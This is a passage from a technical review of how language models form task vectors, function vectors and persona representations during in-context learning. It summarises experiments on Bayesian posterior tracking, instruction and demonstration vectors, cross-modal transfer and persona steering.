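Here μₜ is the average state at that position over all tasks, and ν(sₜ) is a vector for the current token sₜ. The task vector θₖ is the average state in long sequences from task k, minus the average over all tasks. Hendel's group instead used the whole state as the task vector. The weights βₜ,ₖ are never negative and add up to 1, so with three tasks the weighted sum lies inside a triangle with the task vectors at its corners. The sum should start near the centre and move towards one corner as evidence accumulates.

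The proposal breaks down into four properties, where z is the true task.

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| P0, stability | After a long context, the task and the current token fix the state | hₜ − E[hₜ ∣ z, sₜ] → 0 |
| P1, decoupling | The task and the token each add their own vector | hₜ − (μₜ + θ_z + ν(sₜ)) → 0 |
| P2, interpolation | After a shorter context, the state holds a weighted average of task vectors | hₜ ≈ μₜ + Σₖ βₜ,ₖ θₖ + ν(sₜ) |
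| P3, posterior alignment | The weights in that average match the posterior | βₜ,ₖ ≈ P(z = k ∣ s₁, …, sₜ) |

P3 is the strongest. It implies P2, and once the posterior has settled on one task, it also implies P1 and P0.

With three tasks of each kind, the properties mostly held. At the end of the sequence, the task and the current token together accounted for more than 90% of the variation in the state in every layer reported. In a middle layer of the Markov model, the task with the largest weight also had the highest posterior probability at essentially every position tested, and the weights accounted for 98% of the variation in the posterior. With random vectors of the same length, the two top tasks matched only 72% of the time, and the weights accounted for 16% of the variation.

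P1 and P2 did not hold in the last layers of the Markov and regression models, where the state increasingly encodes the prediction itself. In a Markov chain, the next symbol depends jointly on the task and the current symbol, so their contributions no longer simply add in these layers.

These are correlations, so Yan and colleagues also changed the mixture weights. They replaced the task part of the state with a random mixture of task vectors, left the rest of the state unchanged, and compared the output with the prediction that this mixture implies. The KL divergence between output and prediction fell from 0.11 to 0.03 for dice and from 0.23 to 0.06 for Markov chains. In the regression model, the typical error fell from 2.8 to 1.1.

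A model that commits to the most likely task might pass a loose version of this test. But in the Markov model, moving the state to the corner for the most likely task left a divergence of 0.092, compared with 0.062 for the full mixture, so the later layers respond to the proportions in the mixture. Swapping two corners of the triangle gave a divergence of 0.143, so these layers also respond to which corner stands for which task.

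Kwon and colleagues describe the task vector as the concept that the model infers from the demonstrations, and they then condition the answer on that one vector. But if P2 holds, a single vector can carry weights for several candidate tasks, so extracting one vector doesn't show that the model has settled on one task.

### Tasks the model never trained on

A weighted average of three task vectors can represent only mixtures of three tasks. These averages all lie in a plane, but the probabilities of a six-sided die can vary in five independent ways, so a model that predicts well for any die must store something outside that plane. Yan and colleagues proved a general version of this.

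In the next experiment, models trained on three major tasks, which made up 90% of the sequences, and up to 1,024 minor tasks, which shared the remaining 10%. When there were few minor tasks, the models treated a new die as if it were a mixture of the dice they had memorised, but when there were many, they estimated its probabilities from the rolls in the context. Suppose every possible die is equally likely beforehand, and a new die shows 40 sixes in 100 rolls. The best estimate of the chance that the next roll is a six is then (40 + 1)/(100 + 6), or about 39%.

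Both strategies are Bayesian in a sense, but they use different priors. The first averages over the memorised dice and the second over all possible dice. The switch from one to the other depended mainly on how much training data each minor task received. In the Markov experiment, when each task had a fixed share of the data, the models kept retrieving memorised tasks even with 256 minor ones.

Yan and colleagues suppressed different directions in the middle layers to find where each strategy is located. They first suppressed the directions that the major task vectors span, then a few directions at right angles to those, chosen because they mattered for the minor tasks. The table shows how much of the benefit of context each change removed.

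| Sequences | Task-vector directions: major tasks | Task-vector directions: new tasks | Other directions: major tasks | Other directions: new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 211% | 12% | 4% | 96% |
| Regression | 84% | −1% | 3% | 85% |
| Markov chains | 132% | 13% | 2% | 100% |

Figures can exceed 100% because the procedure subtracts more than the whole component, which can make the model perform worse than it would without context. The two sets of directions still have clearly separate roles, one for the memorised tasks and the other for new ones.

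Two random sets of a few directions in a 128-dimensional space are usually nearly at right angles, so finding the same for these two sets is weak evidence. Two other results are stronger evidence. Early in the Markov model's training, the directions that mattered for new tasks overlapped with the task vectors five to nine times as much as expected by chance, and this overlap fell to chance level while the model was learning to handle new tasks. Suppressing the same number of random directions removed only about 3% of the benefit.

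In later layers, the directions for new tasks mostly hold running statistics of the context. For dice, these are how often each face has come up so far, and for Markov chains, how often each symbol has followed the current one. In the regression model, the directions hold the predicted answer rather than the estimated weights. This fits Yang and colleagues' suggestion that deeper models can compute the answer without storing the weights in one place. However, the search covered only two directions, so the weights could be elsewhere.

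### A language of brackets

P0 requires the model to be able to compress a long context into the task and a little recent information. Yan and colleagues built a case where this fails. They took the 16,796 balanced strings of 20 brackets and scattered each string's brackets, in order, among random symbols. The hidden variable was which string the sequence contained.

A small transformer learned to predict these bracket sequences nearly as well as possible, but its states didn't separate into a task part and a token part. At some points, the last three brackets left almost all of the variation unexplained. The number of brackets still open would be a compact summary, but it left 58–84% unexplained, while the complete sequence so far left only about 3%, so the model was storing the history itself. With Markov chains whose next symbol depends on up to ten earlier ones, the states still separated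 into the two parts, so the failure comes from dependence with no fixed limit on its length.

Lists of word pairs are more like the dice example than the brackets example, because each pair is evidence about the same relation and their order matters little. Computer programs and long arguments have many more dependencies between distant parts, and the idea of one vector per task may not apply to them.

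### Pooling evidence, and counting what came next

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy traced how a two-layer transformer builds a vector that identifies a Markov chain. The first layer turns each pair of neighbouring symbols into a vector λ. The second layer's attention averages these vectors, and its multilayer perceptron combines the average with the current symbol to make a prediction:

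φₙ = (1/n) Σᵢ λ(sᵢ₋₁, sᵢ), and prediction = ψ(sₙ, φₙ)

The average φₙ serves as the task vector. When the researchers ran the model on a sequence from chain A but inserted φ from a sequence from chain B, the model predicted with B's probabilities. Linear decoders could read the posterior over the training chains from φ better than they could read the transition frequencies, which agrees with P3.

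Averaging may seem the wrong operation, because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log P(k | s₁, …, sₙ) = log P(k) + Σᵢ log P(sᵢ | sᵢ₋₁, k) − log C

If λ listed the log-probability of a pair under each chain, its average over the pairs would contain everything needed to compute the posterior except the prior and the number of pairs. The experiments don't show that λ takes this form, but they make it easier to see how attention, which can only average, could take part in Bayesian inference.

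The same transformer could learn a different circuit. When trained on more than about 94 chains, it developed an induction head that averages over the symbols that followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. This circuit works on chains the model has never seen. When trained on fewer chains, the model relied on φ and failed on new ones. So in this setting the copying circuit generalises, while the task vector retrieves what the model has memorised. This complicates the contrast between copying and inferring a task, because copying from many matching places amounts to estimating a probability table.

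Gibson and colleagues don't think task vectors are limited to retrieval. In a simplified network without an induction head, φ supported near-optimal prediction on new chains once it had about 100 dimensions, one for each entry in a ten-by-ten table, and the network was trained on enough chains. In the full transformer, the outcome also depended on how long it was trained. With between 94 and roughly 7,000 training chains, the model first generalised and later switched to memorising, which eventually gave a lower loss on those chains. They estimate that above roughly 7,000 chains, the network can no longer store and retrieve them reliably.

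### Prompts that mix several tasks

If large models also weigh several tasks at once, a prompt that mixes demonstrations of different tasks should lead them to divide probability among the tasks' answers. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, tested this on GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B with 20 demonstrations of each task in random order. One prompt contained sums whose answers appeared as digits or as English, French or Spanish words. For the query 91 + 83, Llama-3 70B gave about 52% probability to the answer in digits and 11–22% to the answer in each language.

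In all four sets of tasks tested, each model typically gave noticeable probability to the answers for at least two tasks. The probability was rarely split evenly, even though the demonstrations were divided evenly among the tasks. GPT-3.5, for example, gave much more probability to a country's capital than to its continent or its capitalised name. This bias could come from a prior that favours some tasks or from differences in how hard the tasks are.

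The researchers describe their results with the same averaging formula as the Bayesian account, but call the formula an over-simplification. They then extracted task vectors from mixed prompts in Llama-3 8B. A vector from a prompt with equal shares of two tasks lay roughly on the line between the vectors for the separate tasks. Averaged task vectors explain part of the effect. Inserting a weighted average of two task vectors also made the model split its answers, but it produced more irrelevant output than with a mixed prompt, and the split followed the weights less closely.

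The results fit averaging better than they fit a posterior over one shared task. Xiong and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 model on prompts that each showed a single task, such as copying the second character of a string. They then gave it prompts that mixed two of these tasks, and its output probabilities roughly matched each task's share of the demonstrations. A posterior would strongly favor the task with even slightly more demonstrations. With the 10% error rate used above, each demonstration multiplies the odds in favor of its rule by 0.9/(0.1/99), or 891. If 21 demonstrations show one rule and 19 show the other, the first rule becomes 891², or almost 800,000, times as likely.

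A Bayesian predictor could still match the proportions if one of its candidates were "a mixture of these two tasks". But this GPT-2 model had never seen a mixed prompt, so it was unlikely to have learned that candidate. A simpler explanation is that the model averages what the demonstrations contribute, which places its state between the two tasks in proportion to the number of demonstrations of each. On an ordinary prompt, where all the demonstrations show one task, averaging and Bayesian inference both give that task all the weight.

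When a prompt mixes several tasks, larger models divide probability among the tasks' answers more accurately. Xiong and colleagues gave Qwen-1.5 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters a mixture of six operations on a two-digit number, including doubling and squaring it. The larger models generally ranked more of the six correct answers among their top six, and their probabilities were closer to the proportions in the prompt. The split seldom lasts through longer answers, because after the first token the model tends to continue with one task, and the finished answer doesn't show that the other tasks also had probability.

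### From small transformers to large language models

The small transformers show that training can produce a state whose weights track a posterior and control the output. It is harder to establish whether large language models contain such weights, because nobody knows their prior or their list of candidate tasks, so there is no correct posterior to compare with. Researchers also disagree about how these models behave. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites arguments that in-context learning in large models isn't Bayesian, and therefore tests the question separately for each task. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) avoids part of the problem by defining the concept in advance, checking that the demonstrations identify it uniquely, and testing which of its components the model recovers.

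Yan and colleagues looked for the same geometry in 12 pretrained models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using word tasks from Todd's group. For each prompt, they fitted the state as a mixture of five task vectors. After one demonstration, the task with the largest weight was the correct one no more often than chance, but after four it was correct at least 97% of the time. After 20, the weight on the correct task averaged about 0.95. They found a similar build-up for the persona a model adopts.

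The Bayesian account predicts the direction of this change, but may not predict its speed. Anyone who knew that the five tasks were the only options could usually identify antonyms from the single pair "hot: cold". The models may be considering many more tasks, or the weights may measure how far a state has formed rather than how probable the task is. The weights also don't guarantee good performance. Llama-3 8B showed the same pattern as the other models, but its median accuracy was only 8%, which may be partly due to the scoring of first tokens.

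The 12 models also received unnatural tasks, such as repeating a word twice or spelling the answer backwards. In 11 of the models, the states for these tasks lay mostly outside the space that the familiar task vectors span, as in the small transformers. The exception was Gemma 3 4B, which had the highest accuracy of the 12. A familiar task left out of the original set might also lie outside that space, which weakens the comparison. Nobody has yet suppressed these directions in the pretrained models to see which tasks the models then do worse on, so the separation that was clear for dice is only a correlation in these models.

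Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, provide causal evidence from a large model. Their starting point is a Bayesian model in which the task isn't one item on a list but a point β in a space of few dimensions. If β has a standard normal prior and the outputs have noise of variance σ², the remaining uncertainty after seeing inputs with coordinates Z is

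Σ = (I + ZᵀZ/σ²)⁻¹

which shrinks as demonstrations are added. In Llama-3 8B, the estimates for several factual relations did become less scattered with more demonstrations, mostly between the first and the fourth.

They then took prompts whose demonstrations no longer showed a consistent relation and patched in part of the state from intact prompts with the same query. Patching 73 of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 30 raised accuracy from 40.0% to 60.5%, which is 78.8% of the way to the 66.0% that the intact prompts reached. Patching the other 4,023 dimensions had no effect. When they patched in the same 73 dimensions from a prompt for another relation, the model followed that relation 58.8% of the time, compared with 2–3% for random directions or directions from an unrelated task.

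These 73 dimensions probably contain more than the task. Layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, and patching had almost no effect before layer 15, whereas Hendel and colleagues' task vectors worked best at intermediate layers. Labels for the 34 relations could define at most 34 directions, so the other dimensions must reflect something else. The most likely candidate is the answer itself. The intact run has probably computed it by layer 30, and the patch would carry it over because both prompts end in the same query. Hendel and colleagues avoided this problem by extracting their vectors with a dummy query.

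## Whether instructions and examples produce the same representation

Nearly all the vectors described so far came from prompts with demonstrations. A user can also describe the task in words, as in "Map a country to its capital city" followed by "Egypt". A capable model answers "Cairo" either way, although the two prompts share only the query. If each task had one internal representation, both prompts should produce it.

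Researchers have compared instructions and examples by which attention heads carry the task, which direction the resulting vector points in, and how the vector affects the model's behavior. Agreement on one of these doesn't guarantee agreement on the others, because different heads could produce the same vector and one head can produce different vectors on different prompts.

### Function vectors from written instructions

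In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) adapted Todd's method to instructions. They had a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, infer each task from examples and write many short and long instructions for it. The antonym instructions included "Create an opposing term" and "Reverse the semantic meaning". For each model and task, they kept the five instructions that worked best.

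Todd's method scores attention heads on prompts with shuffled labels. An instruction has no labels to shuffle, so Davidson and colleagues replaced each instruction with three kinds of text of about the same length and probability.

| Replacement | Example for "Create an opposing term" |
|---|---|
| Tokens sampled from the model | "cabbage(path_info ===" |
| The start of a Wikipedia passage | "Based in Toledo ," |
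| An instruction for another task | "Change to past state" |

An instruction for another task still indicates that there is a task to do, so this replacement should pick out heads that carry information about which task it is. The other two replacements may also pick out heads that signal only that some task is present. In practice, the top heads differed little across the three, so the researchers averaged the effects over all of them and built each vector from the top 20 heads.

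Across 50 tasks, these vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. Accuracy was much higher with the instructions themselves, reaching 85% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Task information also seems to be spread across more heads with instructions than with demonstrations. In the four Llama models that Davidson and colleagues studied most closely, the top 20 heads for demonstrations had on average 2.2 to 4.8 times as much effect as the top 20 for instructions.

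### How much the two sets of heads share

Of the 20 heads selected for each kind of prompt, 7 were the same in Llama 3.2 3B and 4 in Llama 3.1 8B, in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions. Two random sets of 20 would share fewer than one head on average, so the overlap is much larger than chance would predict, but most of the heads differ.

If the instruction vector and the demonstration vector carry different information, adding both should work better than adding either one, and in three of the four models it did. But the sum of two vectors is usually longer than either, so the gain could come from the added length alone. As a control, Davidson and colleagues added the same vector twice, which sometimes worked as well as adding both, or better. Adding both had a clearer advantage when the test prompts differed from those used to derive the single vector. The gain is therefore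 only weak evidence that instructions and demonstrations contribute different information.

They also built mixed vectors by taking the heads selected on instructions and recording their outputs on demonstrations, or the reverse. Both kinds did worse than the ordinary vectors, but the first mostly lost less accuracy than the second. The next table shows how much each set of heads increased the probability of the correct answer in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

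| Heads selected on | Effect with demonstrations | Effect with instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 0.0147 | 0.0019 |
| Instructions | 0.0037 | 0.0067 |

Davidson and colleagues point out that instruction heads help more with demonstrations (0.0037) than demonstration heads help with instructions (0.0019). They take this as a sign that learning from demonstrations is more basic to these models. However, the top heads generally have larger effects with demonstrations. Instruction heads have 25% of the effect that demonstration heads have with demonstrations, and demonstration heads have 28% of the effect that instruction heads have with instructions. In the other three models, these figures are 16–23% and 33–50%, which reverses the asymmetry. The accuracy of the mixed vectors is better evidence for their view, though it could also reflect stronger task information in the outputs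 recorded on demonstrations.

### When instruction vectors become effective

OLMo 2 7B is useful for studying training because its developers released a version after each stage. The base model learns only to predict text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it to imitate good responses, direct preference optimisation trains it to favour preferred responses over rejected ones, and the last stage uses reinforcement learning.

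Demonstration vectors worked in all four versions. Instruction vectors were less accurate in the base model, improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference optimisation, and changed little in the last stage. Yet the base model answered 82% of queries correctly with the five best instructions in the prompt, and the later versions reached only 83–84%. Training therefore made the task much easier to capture in 20 heads but only slightly improved how well the model followed these simple instructions.

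Davidson and colleagues also inserted instruction vectors from trained models into their base versions. In three base models, the vectors raised accuracy almost as high as they did in the trained models. In the Llama 3.2 base models, they had no effect or slightly lowered accuracy. Some base models can therefore use a task vector even though they don't reliably produce one in a small set of their own attention heads.

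### One relation in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, kept the demonstrations but changed their format. They presented seven relations, including antonyms, plurals, and causes and effects, in open-ended English, open-ended French or Spanish, and English multiple choice. Each multiple-choice prompt listed four options per question and ended in an opening bracket, so the next token had to be a letter. They tested four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

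The cosine similarity of two function vectors is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For the same relation, vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly at right angles. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors grouped by format rather than by relation, and the average similarity within a type of format was 0.90.

The answer letters can't explain this, because the vectors still grouped by format when the model had to write out the chosen word. A difference in which heads the model uses can't fully explain it either, because three heads in Llama 3.1 70B ranked among the top ten in every format. These heads carry task information on both multiple-choice and open-ended prompts, but they encode it differently. On multiple-choice prompts alone, their outputs grouped by relation, but for any one relation, those outputs were nearly at right angles to the outputs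 on open-ended prompts.

### Finding heads that respond to the relation

To look for heads whose output depends on the relation and not the format, Opiełka and colleagues used representational similarity analysis, a method from neuroscience. It compares a head's outputs on every pair of prompts and asks whether the similar pairs are the ones that share a relation. A head's score is

ρ = rank correlation between cos(vᵢ, vₖ) and Dᵢₖ, over all pairs of prompts i and k

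Here vᵢ is the head's output on prompt i, and Dᵢₖ is 1 if prompts i and k show the same relation and 0 otherwise. The table gives invented similarities for two heads on four prompts.

| Pair of prompts | D | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym open-ended, antonym multiple-choice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Plural open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 1 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
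| Antonym multiple-choice, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| Antonym open-ended, plural multiple-choice | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Antonym multiple-choice, plural open-ended | 0 | 0.05 | 0.08 |

Head A's outputs are most alike when the relation matches, so it scores 0.83, the highest possible with these six pairs. Head B's outputs are most alike when the format matches, and it scores 0. The real analysis used 1,050 prompts, or about 550,000 pairs, for each head.

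A concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the highest-scoring heads. It differs from a function vector only in how the heads are chosen. The two sets of heads barely overlap, although they lie in similar layers.

| Model | Shared among top 5 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 |
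| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0 | 4 | 39 | 13 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0 | 1 | 13 | 2 |

The separation is clearest among the highest-ranked heads. Among the top 100, the sets share about three to seven times as many heads as expected by chance, so the two properties are related.

Concept vectors group by relation across formats partly because Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for that property, so steering is a more independent test.

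### Steering "salty" towards its antonym

For the steering test, each prompt contained three examples of one relation, then two English-to-French translations, then a query. Models usually translated the query. Opiełka and colleagues added a vector for the first relation at the last token and measured how the probabilities changed.

When the first relation was antonyms and the query was "salty", Llama 3.1 70B assigned a probability of 49% to the start of the French word "salé" and 2% to "sweet". The next table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points.

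| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| Multiple choice | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

"Su" and "dou" begin the French words "sucré" and "doux", which both mean "sweet". The function vector from French prompts thus conveyed both the relation and the language, while the vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly conveyed the layout. The language signal may be quite general, because function vectors from Spanish prompts also shifted the larger models' outputs towards French.

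The concept vector favoured "sweet" in all three cases. When the prompts were in Spanish, concept vectors from English examples steered the model to the Spanish antonym, such as "muerto" (dead) for "vivo" (alive). The vector seems to strengthen only the relation, with the prompt determining the language.

Function vectors usually had larger effects than concept vectors when their format matched the prompt's, but concept vectors were more consistent across formats. Concept vectors had almost no effect on zero-shot prompts. They could strengthen a relation the prompt already showed but couldn't introduce one.

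Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations, but their experiments don't distinguish between them. Concept vector heads might detect the relation and pass it to the function vector heads, which would resemble the detection and execution features in Gemma. Alternatively, the concept vector heads might belong to a backup circuit that does little in normal use.

### Working in a new context versus being the same vector

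Todd and colleagues extracted function vectors from question-and-answer prompts and found that they still work when inserted into ordinary sentences. Opiełka and colleagues compared vectors for the same task extracted from different prompt formats and found them nearly at right angles. These results are compatible. Two vectors can point in different directions and still make the model do the same task, because later layers may respond to both.

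Patching across formats supports this. Opiełka and colleagues recorded a head's average output on prompts in one format and inserted it into a corrupted prompt in another. The most effective head raised the probability of the correct answer to open-ended English prompts by 0.23 when the outputs came from multiple-choice prompts, and by 0.41 when they came from French prompts. The effective heads were mostly function vector heads, and none of the top five was among the top concept vector heads.

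The transfer isn't symmetrical. Outputs from open-ended English prompts raised the correct multiple-choice answer by at most 0.02. The multiple-choice task also requires the model to match a word to a letter, which the open-ended prompts never show. A vector can therefore work outside its original format and still be a poor template for recognising the same task elsewhere, which complicates monitoring.

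### Heads whose output describes the task

The strongest evidence for a shared mechanism comes from a different way of choosing heads. In *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) converted each head's output directly into the words it most promotes and looked for heads that promote words describing the task, such as "opposite" for antonyms. They called these heads lexical task heads. A head qualified if, in at least 10% of prompts, its top ten words included at least one from a list of words for the task.

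One such head in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct favours "cities" both after "The capital city of Japan is" and after examples such as "Korea: Seoul". When the task is to name a product's maker, it favours "companies". Across 17 tasks, instructions and examples shared an average of 73% of these heads. In the same model, Davidson and colleagues found that instructions and examples shared only 4 of 20 function vector heads.

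The 73% is partly a result of the method, because Yang and colleagues used the same word lists for instructions and examples. They also tested the heads' effect by averaging their outputs, scaling them up and inserting them into zero-shot prompts. Outputs from instructions and from examples raised accuracy by similar amounts, while outputs from a related task, such as naming a country's currency, did not. The heads accounted for between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so in some tasks other parts of the model account for most of it.

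These heads may also partly explain why wording matters. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on the same antonym questions could differ by a factor of four between prompts. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of the lexical task heads, and did so more strongly. Replacing the heads' outputs in failed prompts with scaled-up averages from successful ones corrected some of the answers. Two phrasings can thus use the same heads but produce signals of different strength.

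A competing task can also weaken the signal. After "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". The second example is ambiguous because North Korea is both the missile's producer and its country. With such examples, the heads for "company" became less active and those for "country" became more active.

### Tasks shown in images

A shared representation would be more surprising if one prompt used text and the other used pictures. Luo, Darrell and Bar (2024), in *Vision-Language Models Create Cross-Modal Task Representations*, tested whether representations are shared in this case. They used Hendel's method, which moves the whole state at the last token instead of the outputs of selected heads. Their six tasks included naming a country's capital and a food's colour. They took task vectors from five text examples and inserted them into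 prompts containing only an image. The table gives average accuracy.

| Model | Image alone | Text examples in the prompt | Vector from text examples | Image examples in the prompt | Vector from image examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 | 0% | 18% | 32% | not tested | not tested |
| Mantis-Fuyu | 0% | 9% | 31% | 18% | 20% |
| Idefics2 | 1% | 18% | 51% | 43% | 31% |

The task vector from text examples worked better on images than the examples themselves did. With the examples in the prompt, the models often described the image or repeated the input instead of doing the task. The models had formed a usable vector from the text but failed to apply it to the image.

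In Idefics2, vectors from written instructions were about as accurate as vectors from five text examples, and averaging the two improved accuracy by a further 18%. An average is never longer than the longer of the two vectors, so greater length can't explain this gain, though it might explain the gain in Davidson and colleagues' experiments. Averaging could still have helped by cancelling noise. Luo and colleagues also found that vectors from text and image examples mostly grouped by task in a middle layer.

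This doesn't contradict the results on function vectors. The whole state may contain something that is common to all the prompts but missing from the 20 heads. Or the vectors may differ but have similar effects.

In *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations*, Fu, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) extracted function vectors for relations between objects in a picture, such as "above" or "holding". Each prompt contained four images, with a pair of objects named for each, and a fifth image with only one object named. The model had to name that object's partner. The researchers scored the attention heads using prompts in which each of the four pairs showed a different relation.

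On images of unfamiliar objects, Qwen3-VL, a 4-billion-parameter model, reached 21.3% with four demonstrations and 23.3% with the extracted vector alone. Training the vector further, with the model's weights fixed, raised this to 72.2%. Fu and colleagues also combined the vectors for "above", "below", "left of" and "right of" to cover relations such as "above left", weighting each vector by how well it predicted the answer in a single example. The combined vector reached 45.1%, against 28.7% with four demonstrations. The vectors in these experiments came from images and were used on images, so we don't know whether the word "above" would produce the same vector.

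### What a low similarity can hide

Davidson and colleagues found no common representation with their method, but they acknowledge that this doesn't prove none exists. They studied only function vectors, which leave out the multilayer perceptrons and every position except the last, and their models had at most 8 billion parameters.

Even the nearly perpendicular vectors of Opiełka and colleagues could contain a common part. Suppose each function vector is the sum of a part for the format and a part for the relation:

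v(t, φ) = f(φ) + r(t)

Suppose also that the parts are at right angles to each other and that the format part makes up 90% of the vector's squared length. Two vectors for different relations in the same format then have a cosine similarity of 0.9, while two vectors for the same relation in different formats have a similarity of 0.1, even though r(t) is identical in both. This resembles the pattern in Llama 3.1 70B, and it would explain why a vector from multiple-choice prompts mostly produced a bracket but could still carry the relation into open-ended prompts.

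Opiełka and colleagues argue that cosine similarity should reveal a shared concept if there is one. Researchers could test this by subtracting each format's average vector before comparing relations. If vectors for the same relation then pointed in similar directions across formats, differences between the formats would have been hiding a shared representation.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) provides some evidence that such a correction could work. It studies vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposing concepts. Changing the prompt format shifted these vectors mostly in the same few directions, with ten directions accounting for 71–75% of the shift, compared with 0.2–0.3% if the shifts had been random. These vectors stand for concepts rather than tasks, so function vectors may not behave the same way.

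## Personas inferred from the context

A prompt can convey a character as well as a task. If every earlier answer in a conversation is callous, the next answer is more likely to be callous too, even if nothing in the prompt describes the speaker as callous. A persona here is a set of traits and attitudes that shapes a model's answers to many different questions. The Bayesian account treats it as another hidden variable that the model infers from the context.

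Personas are harder to study than word tasks because a callous answer could come from a persona the model has inferred, from copying a tone, or from following instructions the prompt seems to imply.

### Examples as evidence and steering as a prior

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) studied five personas. Three each show one of the "dark triad" personality traits (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). Of the other two, one believes that there are no moral truths and the other that life has no meaning. Each persona has 1,000 questions, which ask whether the model would make a given statement. The answer that fits the persona is "yes" for half of the statements and "no" for the other half, so a model can't match the persona by repeating one answer.

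Each prompt contains up to 128 of these questions with the persona's answers, followed by a new question. No line names the persona, although a single statement can come close to describing it.

The researchers consider only two possibilities, the persona c and its absence c′. By Bayes' rule, a prompt x changes the odds between them as follows:

log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + log [P(x | c) / P(x | c′)]

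The first term on the right is the prior and the second is the evidence from the prompt. If every example counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to the number of examples N. Earlier work had found that language models gain less from each additional example, so Bigelow and colleagues let the evidence grow as γN^(1−α), where γ is the strength of the examples and α determines how quickly the weight of each additional example falls.

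Steering adds m times a fixed vector to the residual stream. They expect this to shift the log odds by the same amount, am, whatever the prompt contains, and therefore describe it as a change in the prior. The full equation is

log odds = am + b + γN^(1−α)

where b is the log prior odds without steering. The next table shows the probability of an answer that fits the persona, using the invented values a = 1, b = −4, γ = 1 and α = 0.5.

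| Examples | Steering away (m = −1) | No steering | Steering towards (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 12% |
| 4 | 5% | 12% | 27% |
| 9 | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| 16 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| 25 | 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 64 | 95% | 98% | 99% |

The persona becomes more likely than its absence when the log odds pass zero, at

N* = [−(am + b)/γ]^(1/(1−α))

With these values, N* is 16 without steering, 9 when steering towards the persona and 25 when steering away from it. The equation predicts that behaviour changes slowly at first, then quickly, then levels off. Bigelow and colleagues call the change sudden, but it can take many examples. In the table, the unsteered probability rises from 12% at 4 examples to 88% at 36.

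They tested the equation on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with 25 numbers of examples and 33 steering strengths, using 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They computed the steering vector by subtracting the model's average activation for one kind of answer from its average for the opposite kind. They then fitted the four constants and predicted the model's behaviour at steering strengths left out of the fit. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98 on average across the five personas, and the predicted crossover points correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The equation fit Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B about as well overall, though Llama 3.1 70B began to match the persona after only a few examples.

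These results are good evidence that examples and steering add up in log odds, but weaker evidence that the model infers a persona. The equation treats the probability of the persona and the probability of the matching answer as the same thing, so the experiment never measures the persona separately. If examples and steering each just made the matching answer more likely, the curves could look the same. The equation also fits a task with no character, in which the model learns swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news (correlation 0.96). Because each test question comes from the same set as the examples, the experiment doesn't show whether the persona carries over to unrelated topics.

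Describing steering as a change in the prior is partly a choice of words, since a fixed amount of extra evidence would have the same effect on the odds. The description also doesn't fit every result. Very strong steering pushed the answers towards 50% regardless of how many examples the prompt contained, and steering had no clear effect on the small model Phi-4-mini.

It is also unclear whether the examples move the model's internal state along the steering vector. When Bigelow and colleagues extracted vectors from prompts that already contained examples, even one example made the vector much less similar to the original. These vectors steered the model less than the original did when scaled to the same length. Examples and steering may produce the same answer by changing the model's internal state in different ways.

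### Estimates that rise and fall

The examples in those prompts all favour the same persona, so the estimate can only rise. Ordinary text is less consistent. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), some of the same researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B Instruct short stories and, after each sentence, asked it to rate the story so far from 0 to 10 for six emotions. In one story, the happiness rating drops when the hero falls into a hole. The sadness rating rises when he finds frightened creatures trapped further down, and both changes reverse when he rescues them.

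The researchers also ran the model on the story text alone, without a question about emotions, and trained probes on the state at the last token. On new stories, the probes predicted the ratings with a typical error of 0.9 points. The model's state therefore contained information about the ratings before anyone asked for one.

When the researchers steered the model towards sadness, anger ratings also rose and happiness ratings fell. Adding a probe's direction at one layer had little effect because later layers cancelled the change, but adding it across seven layers changed the ratings. This is causal evidence that the model keeps a running estimate of the story's mood. That estimate is distinct from the model's own character, so a model can represent a story as sad and still answer cheerfully.

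### Drifting away from the assistant

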